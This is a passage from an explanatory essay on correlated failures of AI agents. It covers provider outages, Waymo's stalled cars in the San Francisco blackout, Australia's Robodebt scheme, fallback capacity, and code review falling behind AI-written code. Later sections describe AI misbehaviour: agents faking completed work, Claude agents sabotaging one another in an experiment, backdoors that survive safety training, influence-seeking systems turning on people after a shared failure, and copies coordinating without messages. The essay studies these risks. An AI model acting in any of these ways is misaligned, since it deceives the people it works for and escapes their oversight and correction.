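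The evidence for this is thin. The US government found no sign that the outages were linked. Microsoft traced its own to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. It said neither AI nor agents had caused the outage. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA director of cybersecurity, said only that she suspected hurried updates at that agency. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses they revealed might be connected.

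### When a provider stops answering

The most ordinary shared cause of failure is an outage at the model's provider. Anthropic had many outages in 2026. On 4 February its app, its developer interface and its programming tool Claude Code all failed for 35 minutes, according to its status notice *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026). On 26 and 27 March, poor network performance caused errors in two of its models for hours, according to Pingoru (2026), a site that copies companies' status notices. On 2 June a bug in the part of Claude Code that splits a large task among several helper agents caused another outage, and on 29 July the servers returned overload errors. An outage-tracking service counted 155 reported outages between January and the end of July, most of them presumably small, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (2026).

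On 23 November 2026, customers got errors from at least five Claude models at once for an hour and 18 minutes (IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026)). A company that ran its agents on two Claude models, so that one could back up the other, would have gained little from the backup that morning. Two days later some of OpenAI's services failed, including ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex, as Irtafax's *Збій у ChatGPT 25 листопада* (2026) reported from Ukraine. As of that afternoon, OpenAI had not published a cause.

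A company that could switch between Anthropic and OpenAI would have had few problems on either day. Switching protects less well against shared misjudgements than against outages, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answer but their data centres are unlikely to fail in the same hour.

Switching providers works only while the others have enough spare capacity. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 60% of their capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, those two rise to 90%. If each had been at 70%, they would rise to 105% and start refusing requests, and the first outage would have spread to all three. With n equal providers, this happens when each is using more than (n−1)/n of its capacity. Lichfield's fictional 2028 disaster starts with a similar rush from one cloud company to others. The 2026 outages involved no such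 rush, but Anthropic has blamed some of its earlier outages on demand that exceeded its computing capacity, so capacity was already short even without a competitor's customers arriving.

These outages did little harm because most of the affected agents were writing software. During one outage in August, a user predicted that people who had left agents running overnight "will find their work undone in the morning" (Hindustan Times' *Claude down*). Anthropic's status page typically shows over 99% uptime over any 90 days, but even 99% uptime allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in that period. A programmer can wait that long, but a hospital that had handed its admissions to agents would need to have kept enough staff who knew how to admit patients.

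Customers can also lose a model for political reasons. In early 2026 the Trump administration directed US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI after the company objected to its use for violence, weapons development and mass surveillance (Business Standard's *Anthropic Claude outage*). For an agency that relied on Claude, such an order has the same effect as an outage, except that engineers cannot fix it.

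### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The traffic lights went out, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the streets.

Waymo's cars are agents that act in the world, though they do not run on a chatbot, and they share software that Waymo updates across the whole fleet. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop before crossing, and sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm that crossing is safe. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog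 built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

The city's account is harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarising a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026, reported that over 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. The two accounts are compatible, since a car can cross several dark junctions and stall at the next. Only Waymo could say how long its cars had blocked the streets and how many people it had available to help them, and its representatives declined to do so at the hearing.

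The blackout was a common cause of the cars' problems. The cars did not pass faults to one another, but their requests for help all went into the same queue. In an invented example, a thousand cars each need help once every ten hours, and staff can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day the staff receive 100 requests an hour. If a blackout makes every car ask once an hour, they receive 1,000, and the backlog grows by 700 an hour. Staffing that is ample for scattered problems can therefore be overwhelmed when all the agents meet the same problem at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a safety measure when its fleet was smaller.

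Waymo suspended its service that day, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Normal service had resumed by Sunday evening, after power returned to most of the city (SiliconANGLE (2025)). The company also gave every car more information about power cuts so that it would hesitate less. Updating the whole fleet in this way can quickly remove a shared weakness, but it could also introduce one as quickly.

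The harm was small, except perhaps to the patient waiting for that ambulance. The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, so cars could lose contact with the people meant to help them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) considered the effect of hundreds of stalled cars in an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators who have seen a company mishandle a blackout should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). In an earthquake, clear roads would matter far more, and the staff who fetch stalled cars would have other emergencies to deal with.

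### What agents control in utilities

Reid and colleagues' closest example of an AI agent in charge of a utility is a trial at Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company. The agents detect unplanned failures in the network's equipment and restore service on their own by moving important programs to healthy hardware. Microsoft sells an agent that responds to faults in a customer's computer systems in much the same way.

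Agents that move work off failing equipment might overload the machines still working, as switching between providers could, if several of them wrongly judged the same equipment to be failing. But Telstra is only trialling such agents in its own network, and its engineers can presumably still do the job themselves.

Electricity and water companies appear to be more cautious. The Gradient Institute's electricity example and the blackout in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* are both invented. Utilities have used automatic controls for decades, but these follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. In December 2025 the cyber security agencies of the US, Australia and several other countries published guidance advising operators who use AI in industrial control systems to keep people responsible for safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, and companies do not have to publish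 what they let agents do, so there may be uses outsiders don't know about.

Keeping AI out of its control room does not protect a utility from agents it doesn't own. Orders from a million households' agents could disrupt a grid operator, and so could a public announcement like the one in the Gradient Institute's example.

### One faulty rule for everyone

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government applied one faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people through a scheme known as Robodebt, which used no AI. The government compared what people on welfare had reported earning with their tax records, and demanded money back from those who seemed to have earned more.

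Welfare payments in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total. The scheme divided the total by 26 and assumed equal earnings in every fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and receive benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their yearly total would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate a debt as if they had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. People who disagreed had to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips from years before.

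Officials had used averaging before, but a person had usually looked at each case and asked employers for details. Without that step, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement with those affected said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

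Errors caused by a faulty rule are harder to detect and correct than clerks' random errors. Suppose clerks decide a million cases and get 2% of them wrong at random. Some of the 20,000 mistakes will be too generous and others too harsh, and someone who appeals will probably get a clerk who decides correctly. Now suppose the clerks follow a rule that gives the wrong result for the 2% of people whose income varies most during the year. There are still 20,000 mistakes, but all of them are too harsh and affect people with insecure work. A second official who applies the same rule will confirm the first decision, and comparing offices will show that their decisions are perfectly consistent.

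A uniform error should be easier to correct once someone has proved it. One court case in November 2019 was enough to overturn the legal basis of Robodebt, and the government later refunded the money. But that took more than four years, although government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging in individual cases. The department did not appeal, so no higher court had to consider the issue, and the department kept applying averaging to everyone else.

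Of these cases, Robodebt came closest to causing lasting harm. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands for repayment, and many other people had gone into debt or lost trust in public services. Yet Robodebt was the slowest and simplest of the systems. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, and its engineers were as eager as they were to get the computers working again. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, looked like people who owed money, and the institution that could have stopped the scheme was relying on the savings.

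A model that made decisions like Robodebt's would probably be harder to challenge. Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could check it with a calculator. A language model's tendency to distrust a certain kind of applicant is not written down anywhere, and a lawyer would need the results of many cases to show that it exists. If housing, tax and immigration agencies used the same model, the tendency could appear in all their decisions at once, and no agency would have a reason to compare its mistakes with the others'.

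Governments have so far mostly used AI to sort and draft. The British government's Consult tool groups responses to public consultations into themes, which officials then read. Since January 2026, companies working for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, have used AI to screen requests for certain treatments in six states, but only a clinician may refuse a request.

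A tool that only writes drafts can still spread the same fault widely. If Consult regularly overlooked one kind of objection, that objection would be missing from the summaries in every department that used the tool, and officials would notice only if they read the original responses. Requiring a clinician to approve each refusal is a stronger safeguard, as long as the clinician has time to reach their own view of each case.

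## How small delegations add up

An official who reads only an AI's summary of a public consultation has handed over part of the decision, even if the official still signs it. Each such step is small, and whoever takes it usually has a good reason. Together, many such steps, or *cumulative delegation*, can use up a society's *fallback capacity*, the share of a function that people or other systems could take over immediately if the AI agents performing it failed.

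### Good reasons for each step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes several pressures that push companies to delegate to AI. If one company lets AI make decisions quickly and cheaply, a rival that has a person check each decision loses customers until it checks less. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can start another copy of a model for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but face few comparable costs for agents.

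Kulveit and colleagues call another pressure *anticipatory disinvestment*. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, students avoid that work and employers stop training people for it, perhaps years before AI can do it well. The resulting shortage of skilled people becomes a reason to use AI. People who already have a skill can also lose it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that programmers who rely on AI for a long time become worse at checking its output.

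Companies also reorganise around their agents, because that is how they benefit from a new technology. The computers that companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only alongside new workflows and skills, as He and colleagues point out. But reorganising around agents makes it harder to go back to working without them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents. No outside supplier maintains such software, so if the agents became unavailable, the organisation would need its own programmers who understood it.

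Delegating work to AI agents can save a company money but cost society more. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain has agents check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Keeping enough pharmacists to do the checks by hand would cost the chain $1 million a year. The model fails badly once in twenty years, and without those pharmacists the chain would then lose $10 million in sales, an average of $0.5 million a year. The chain therefore saves money by letting them go. But if the failure also does $30 million of harm to patients, which the chain doesn't pay for, the total loss averages $2 million a year, twice what the pharmacists cost.

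### When the fallback no longer covers a failure

Suppose that agents perform part of a function and that the model behind some of them fails. The share of the function that nobody performs is

unserved share = (share delegated × share of agents on the failed model) − fallback capacity

or zero if the fallback covers the whole failure.

If a country's pharmacies have delegated 30% of their checks to AI agents and 40% of those agents run on a model that fails, 12% of the checks stop. Pharmacists with enough spare time to do 15% of the checks can cover them all. If the pharmacies have delegated 80%, 32% of the checks stop, and if pharmacists have time for only 5% by then, 27% go undone. The table adds two stages in between, and all the figures are illustrative.

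| Share delegated | Share of agents on the failed model | Fallback capacity | Unserved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| 65% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| 80% | 40% | 5% | 27% |

While the model works, patients get their medicine at every stage, so nobody notices the difference between the first row and the last. With a fallback of 15%, a failure does no damage until the pharmacies have delegated more than 37.5% of the checks. Beyond that, delegating another ten percentage points of the checks adds four points to the loss, while losing ten points of fallback by letting spare pharmacists go adds ten.

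Using more models helps if the fault is confined to one of them. With 80% of the work delegated and a fallback that can cover 5%, the loss falls to 11% if the failed model runs a fifth of the agents, and to zero if sixteen models have equal shares. But if all sixteen misread the same warning label, using sixteen would be no better than using one.

The formula also assumes that people notice the failure. If the model keeps running and approves dangerous prescriptions, nobody calls in the spare pharmacists. The formula doesn't account for how long the failure lasts, either. A country could put up with losing 27% of its prescription checks for an afternoon, but after a month people would probably have died from taking the wrong drugs or going without the right ones.

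### Checking that falls behind

Programming offers the best evidence of people losing control of delegated work, because companies record who checks each change to their code. A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at an unnamed, mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should, within a year, double the number of changes each engineer completed. The company came close to doubling its output in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written.

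The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and the other human reviews were approvals without comment.

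For every 100 code changes at the company in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Of these, the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number on which people had commented rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group did more careful work than before but still fell behind. They were also no less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes by the same author in the same month, so the company seems to have relaxed its checking generally rather than come to trust AI's code in particular.

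The code did not get visibly worse. Engineers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and engineers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon afterwards than a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss many kinds of defect. If the reviewing tools had the same blind spots as the agents that wrote the code, they would have missed the same faults, some of which could still be in the code. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so its output probably rose more than most companies can expect.

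Public code shows a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and that rate hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Other people reviewed under 30% of the changes from those who operate whole fleets of agents. The rate for that group was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents explain only part of the difference.

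*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI's help closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when the author did not own the code, and so was less likely to know it, than when the author was a core member of the project. The pattern was the opposite for changes made without AI.

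### Getting what one can measure

People who cannot check how work gets done have to judge it by its results. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano built the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* on this problem. He observes that trial and error is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no such test for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning can try vastly more strategies than people can, so it widens the gap between how well people can reach the two kinds of goal.

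People would therefore give AI systems stand-ins for what they want, such as profit in place of useful products, or fewer complaints in place of less crime. At first the stand-in and the real goal would improve together. Later the systems would find ways to improve only the stand-in. A police force run this way might suppress complaints and hide its failures. Investors might own ever more valuable shares while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world.

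For a while people would notice problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would also become too complex for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that pursue some measure of their own. By then, millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal would resist large-scale reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

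In his later talk, Christiano explained how this could follow from ordinary management. The less people understand about a field, the more sense it makes to let an AI act and train it on the outcome. Companies would also automate the work of introducing AI into a new field, which now requires somebody to understand that field.

The doubtful step in Christiano's argument is that people would lose the ability to correct the measures. He gives no evidence for it, and people have other ways of finding out that a measure has gone wrong. Burglary victims and their neighbours know about the burglary whatever the police statistics show. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, which societies have lived with for a long time. The outcome depends on whether AI systems would get better at misleading people faster than people got better at noticing, and nobody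 knows how to measure that in advance.

### A failure with no way back

The scenario in the second half of the essay ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano supposes that training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and that these behave well because useful systems get more influence. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people handled these incidents well enough, they might never see a failure large enough to persuade them to pay for expensive safeguards.

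Meanwhile society would hand over more of its work, until it could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems would have a reason to stop cooperating, because misbehaving might give them control of what was left. Earlier, people would probably have shut down any system that misbehaved.

Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. The shock would make a few systems fail. Their failures would put other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, so those would fail too, and frightened people would make mistakes of their own. In this cascade, the common shock and the shared lack of preparation matter as much as the links between the systems.

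The prescription example shows how heavy dependence could make such a disaster enormous, but not that the disaster would be permanent. People could train new pharmacists, and they have rebuilt whole cities after worse events. Christiano similarly says that his scenario differs from an ordinary accident because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people probably could not get rid of them. The argument for permanence therefore depends on the supposition that training would produce such systems, and he writes that he does not know how often it would.

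In the talk he worried that people might make things worse by correcting the small failures. If developers train AI systems never to repeat the misbehaviour they catch, some systems may learn to behave, but others may learn that only misbehaviour too large to correct is worthwhile. He also said that if the problem is real, clear evidence will probably appear first in laboratory experiments.

In both the essay and the talk, AI spreads widely before it becomes dangerous, but Christiano notes that this order is less likely the faster AI improves. If progress is very fast, he expects basically the same problems to arise inside an AI lab, before customers have come to depend on the systems.

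### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues need neither an accident nor a system with unwanted aims. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
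3. If AI does the work, the systems need people less, and people lose influence over them.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will achieve those results more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to change the law.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and in the extreme case may be unable to feed themselves.

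The argument depends mostly on its second step. About 60% of US output goes to paying workers, and governments depend on their taxes. Governments also need people as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. They argue that other governments would be in a similar position if AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing.

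Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution rescues a failing one, this can just move the problem. If people lose their jobs and the government supports them with taxes on AI, they have an income again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Their loss of influence could also be hard to see, because they might stay rich for a long time while a growing share of the economy served purposes unrelated to them.

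The third step is the weakest. It requires AI to become better than people at almost all work and institutions to neglect people they no longer need. Norway has relied partly on oil revenue for decades and remains a democracy with generous public services, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil. People who cannot work still vote, and many states look after them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those people live among many others whose work the state needs.

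Their argument also depends little on monoculture. Ten thousand different models, each doing exactly what its user asked, could displace people as thoroughly as copies of one model, so dividing the market among more providers would not help. The same is true of the slow loss of control that Christiano describes in the first half of his essay.

### One blow or many small ones

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that harms such as surveillance or the loss of trust in news may be early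 stages of this process, though other writers usually treat them as ethical problems unrelated to human extinction.

The accumulative path begins with many separate AI systems, each disturbing one part of society. The disturbances spread to neighbouring parts and reinforce one another, so society becomes less able to absorb each new one. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which forged videos have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals can get into almost everything through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot cooperate because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

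The same people often serve as the fallback for several services at once. A retired nurse who could help out at a hospital might also be the person who would look after the grandchildren if the schools closed. If five services count on the same reserve, and it can cover only one of them, each looks safe on its own, but a failure of all five would leave four without help. An attack on the power grid would affect nearly every service at the same time.

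Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, but replies that the world is now far more connected, so trouble in one place spreads everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This reply is weak, because economies and supply chains recovered even though Covid-19 spread everywhere within months. Her scenario also leaves unclear how much the slow build-up contributes. A blackout across three continents would be a terrible disaster even for a healthy society, and the scenario doesn't show that a healthy society would have recovered where this one did not.

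In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that technologies have always changed in response. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

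This is a good objection to any scenario that presents the outcome as the natural end of present trends, but it doesn't establish how quickly people push back. Australia's Robodebt scheme met resistance from the start and still ran for more than four years. Jedlička isn't reassured by the prospect of conflict either, because he thinks the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to the *expectation* of very advanced AI, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

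### How far delegation has gone

A more direct objection is that very little of this delegation is happening. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, even outside safety-critical fields, because organisations take a long time to change. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI, because companies have their own reasons not to rely on systems they cannot control.

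The figures for American firms mostly support them on speed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, with between 20% and 23% expecting to use it within six months. Companies were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share of AI users to grow by more than a quarter within six months and it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 their forecasts had become accurate, according to a government study reported by TechInformed, and just over 21% were using AI in the second quarter of 2026.

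These percentages understate AI's reach, since most businesses are small and large ones use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Growth is hard to judge because that month the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, the share had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, from a low base. None of these surveys distinguishes firms whose staff ask a chatbot for help with letters from firms that let agents act.

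In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue said in May and June 2026 that they were scaling agents in at least one function, meaning they had gone beyond trials. A year earlier, the figure was 27%. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. About a fifth of all respondents said the cost of running AI was limiting their use of it. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people, who may work for companies unusually keen on AI and may not all mean the same thing by "scaling".

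Even in the most common function, only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents. Suppose that their organisations do 12% of the work in that function and have delegated all of it, which is surely an overestimate. If 40% of the agents ran on one model and it failed, 4.8% of the work would stop, and even the reduced fallback of 5% in the pharmacy example would cover that. Large organisations are further ahead, so the organisations scaling agents could do more than 12% of the work, but delegation across the whole economy is probably still too limited for a failure to do much lasting damage.

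Staff numbers also seem to be falling more slowly than companies expect. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, and about half as many now report that it did. This year 39% expect a reduction. But job cuts are only a rough measure of fallback capacity, because an organisation could keep all its staff and still lose the ability to do a task by hand if nobody had practised it for three years.

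Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that people stay in control, but the evidence from the software company that He and colleagues studied supports this part of their reply less well. Within a year, agents were writing most of the code, and the share of changes that no person reviewed had almost tripled. The company had good reason to want control of its own product, yet by the available measures it lost nothing by reviewing less. Adoption can therefore be very fast within one function once it starts, even if it is slow across the economy.

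Software may be a special case because programmers can test code automatically and undo a bad change in minutes, so they risk less by delegating than a surgeon or a grid operator would. But cautious industries buy software from less cautious ones. A hospital that lets no agent make decisions about patients may still run its wards on programs that agents wrote and its suppliers' engineers have only partly read.

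## When many copies share an unwanted aim

Delegation could do harm even if every agent pursued exactly the goal its user had set. Christiano's influence-seeking systems raise the further possibility that training gives a model an aim nobody wanted, which every copy then has. An *aim* here is a result that an agent keeps working towards despite obstacles, whatever is going on inside the model.

Varied tasks protect less against a shared aim than against shared errors, because an aim can affect almost any task. If training has taught a model to get its work marked as complete by any means, a copy that writes software and a copy that settles insurance claims may both fake results, although they have never read the same document. An aim is also harder to correct than an error. When a bank blocks a payment that an agent made by mistake, the matter usually ends there, but an agent that intended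 to make the payment would look for another way.

Copies with the same aim could act alike without any agreement among them, just as drivers who can't talk to one another all brake at a red light. They could also cooperate by exchanging messages and dividing up the work. Cooperation would make them far more capable, but they would need a way to communicate and would have to be willing to act on each other's behalf.

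Copies with the same weights won't necessarily cooperate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents slightly different goals in a shared codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some resorted to sabotage. Customers' agents have conflicting goals every day, since one customer's agent sells what another's buys. To unite the copies, an unwanted aim would have to be strong enough to override the instructions that set them against each other.

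### Four steps to a joint failure

The argument for a catastrophe of this kind runs:

1. Training leaves a hidden flaw in a model's aims.
2. The developer's tests miss it.
3. All customers receive the flawed model.
4. A condition that many copies meet at about the same time triggers the flaw.

Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe, so an unwanted aim that produces the same behaviour as the intended one during training earns the same reward, and training does not select against it. Nobody knows how often this happens. It is easier to accept that a model with such an aim would reach many customers, although those who stay on an older version would escape a flaw introduced in a newer one.

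A flaw can't easily both escape testing and appear everywhere at once. Suppose a flaw appears at random in one situation out of 100,000. A developer that runs 100,000 varied tests has a 37% chance of never seeing it. But if a million agents each deal with 100 situations a day, the flaw will appear about 1,000 times on the first day, and somebody will probably notice before long. To stay hidden until it does great damage, a flaw needs a trigger that hardly ever occurs in tests or ordinary use and then reaches many agents at once. The outbreak of a war might be such a trigger, because the news would reach agents everywhere on the same morning. Testers can simulate a war, but they can't be sure that a model would respond to a real one in the same way.

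Anderson argues that something in an agent's situation may make it misbehave, even if the copies don't all conceal a fixed aim. The behaviour can then spread to other copies through messages or through a website or codebase they share. He considers this less dangerous than copies that wait for a signal to act together. But it weakens the common reassurance that today's models don't seem to pursue one goal of their own across many situations. He also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to contain for now.

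### Safeguards with the same weak points

Developers use several methods to give models the aims they want, so an unwanted aim should remain only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the chance of this depends heavily on whether the methods fail together. If there are ten methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%. If only a tenth of each method's failures have a common cause, the chance is about 1%.

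The paper examines which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven methods. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from people's ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three may fail under the same five conditions: if a model's abilities grow very far or very suddenly, if it learns early in training to fake good behaviour, if later training on a narrow task worsens its behaviour elsewhere, if its work is as hard to check as to do, or if it applies what it has learned to new situations in a dangerous way.

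Other methods have different weak points. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act, to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so competing companies are unlikely to adopt it. Combining two other methods looks more practical. In one, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the other, engineers adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Together these would cover nearly all the weak points. The clear exception is dangerous behaviour in new situations, which is the failure that the argument about customers' agents depends on.

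In the experiment most relevant to hidden flaws, which Dung and Mai cite, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including learning from people's ratings and practice against deliberately difficult inputs, did not remove the bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a hidden flaw can survive training, but it provides little evidence of how often one arises by accident, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

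Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table records judgements rather than measurements, and two methods that share a weakness may not both fail on the same model. They also leave out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring. But if they are right about the cheap methods, a customer who switches to a rival company's model may get a similar flaw, because the rival probably trained its model in much the same way.

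### Agreement without messages

Copies that can't communicate can act together only if each correctly guesses what the others will do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well language models do this. In November 2025 they gave 301 people in the United States and 16 models twelve open-ended prompts, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if their answer matched that of another randomly chosen participant, and the rest earned one if the two answers differed. The people could win an extra dollar, while the models were only told that there was a reward. Each model answered every prompt 50 times under each rule, with no memory of its earlier answers.

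The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, averaged over the questions.

| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models changed their answers when matching was rewarded. They chose the number 1 in 78.8% of those answers, compared with 5.8% when any number would do. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, so the copies seem to succeed by making similar guesses about which answer is obvious, rather than by using the fact that they are copies.

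An agreement rate also limits how far a whole population can scatter. If a fraction p₁ of the copies gives the most common answer, p₂ the next most common, and so on, the chance that two copies agree is

A = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Let A be the probability that two randomly chosen copies give the same answer to a question, and p₁ the share of copies that give the most common answer. A can't be larger than p₁ or smaller than p₁², so p₁ lies between A and the square root of A. If two copies agree 72% of the time, between 72% and 85% of copies give the most common answer. If copies with an unwanted aim were equally good at guessing when the others would act, most of them could act at the same moment without exchanging messages.

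Naming a colour is very different from acting against one's users, though. The models faced no penalty for a wrong guess, whereas an agent that acts too early reveals the flaw to everyone. The models could also concentrate on the guessing game, while a customer's agent has other work to do.

The models were worse than people at choosing differently. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer 93% of the time even when only different answers earned a reward, though for DeepSeek-R1 the rate was 11%. The models could come up with other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. If a company tells its agents to spread out, for example by moving to different backup servers, they may crowd together unless it gives them some way to choose at random. The same weakness would make an unwanted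 aim easier to investigate. Copies that struggle to behave differently would also struggle to hide in different ways, so an investigator who had caught one would know what to look for in the others.

### Seven hundred agents join an attack

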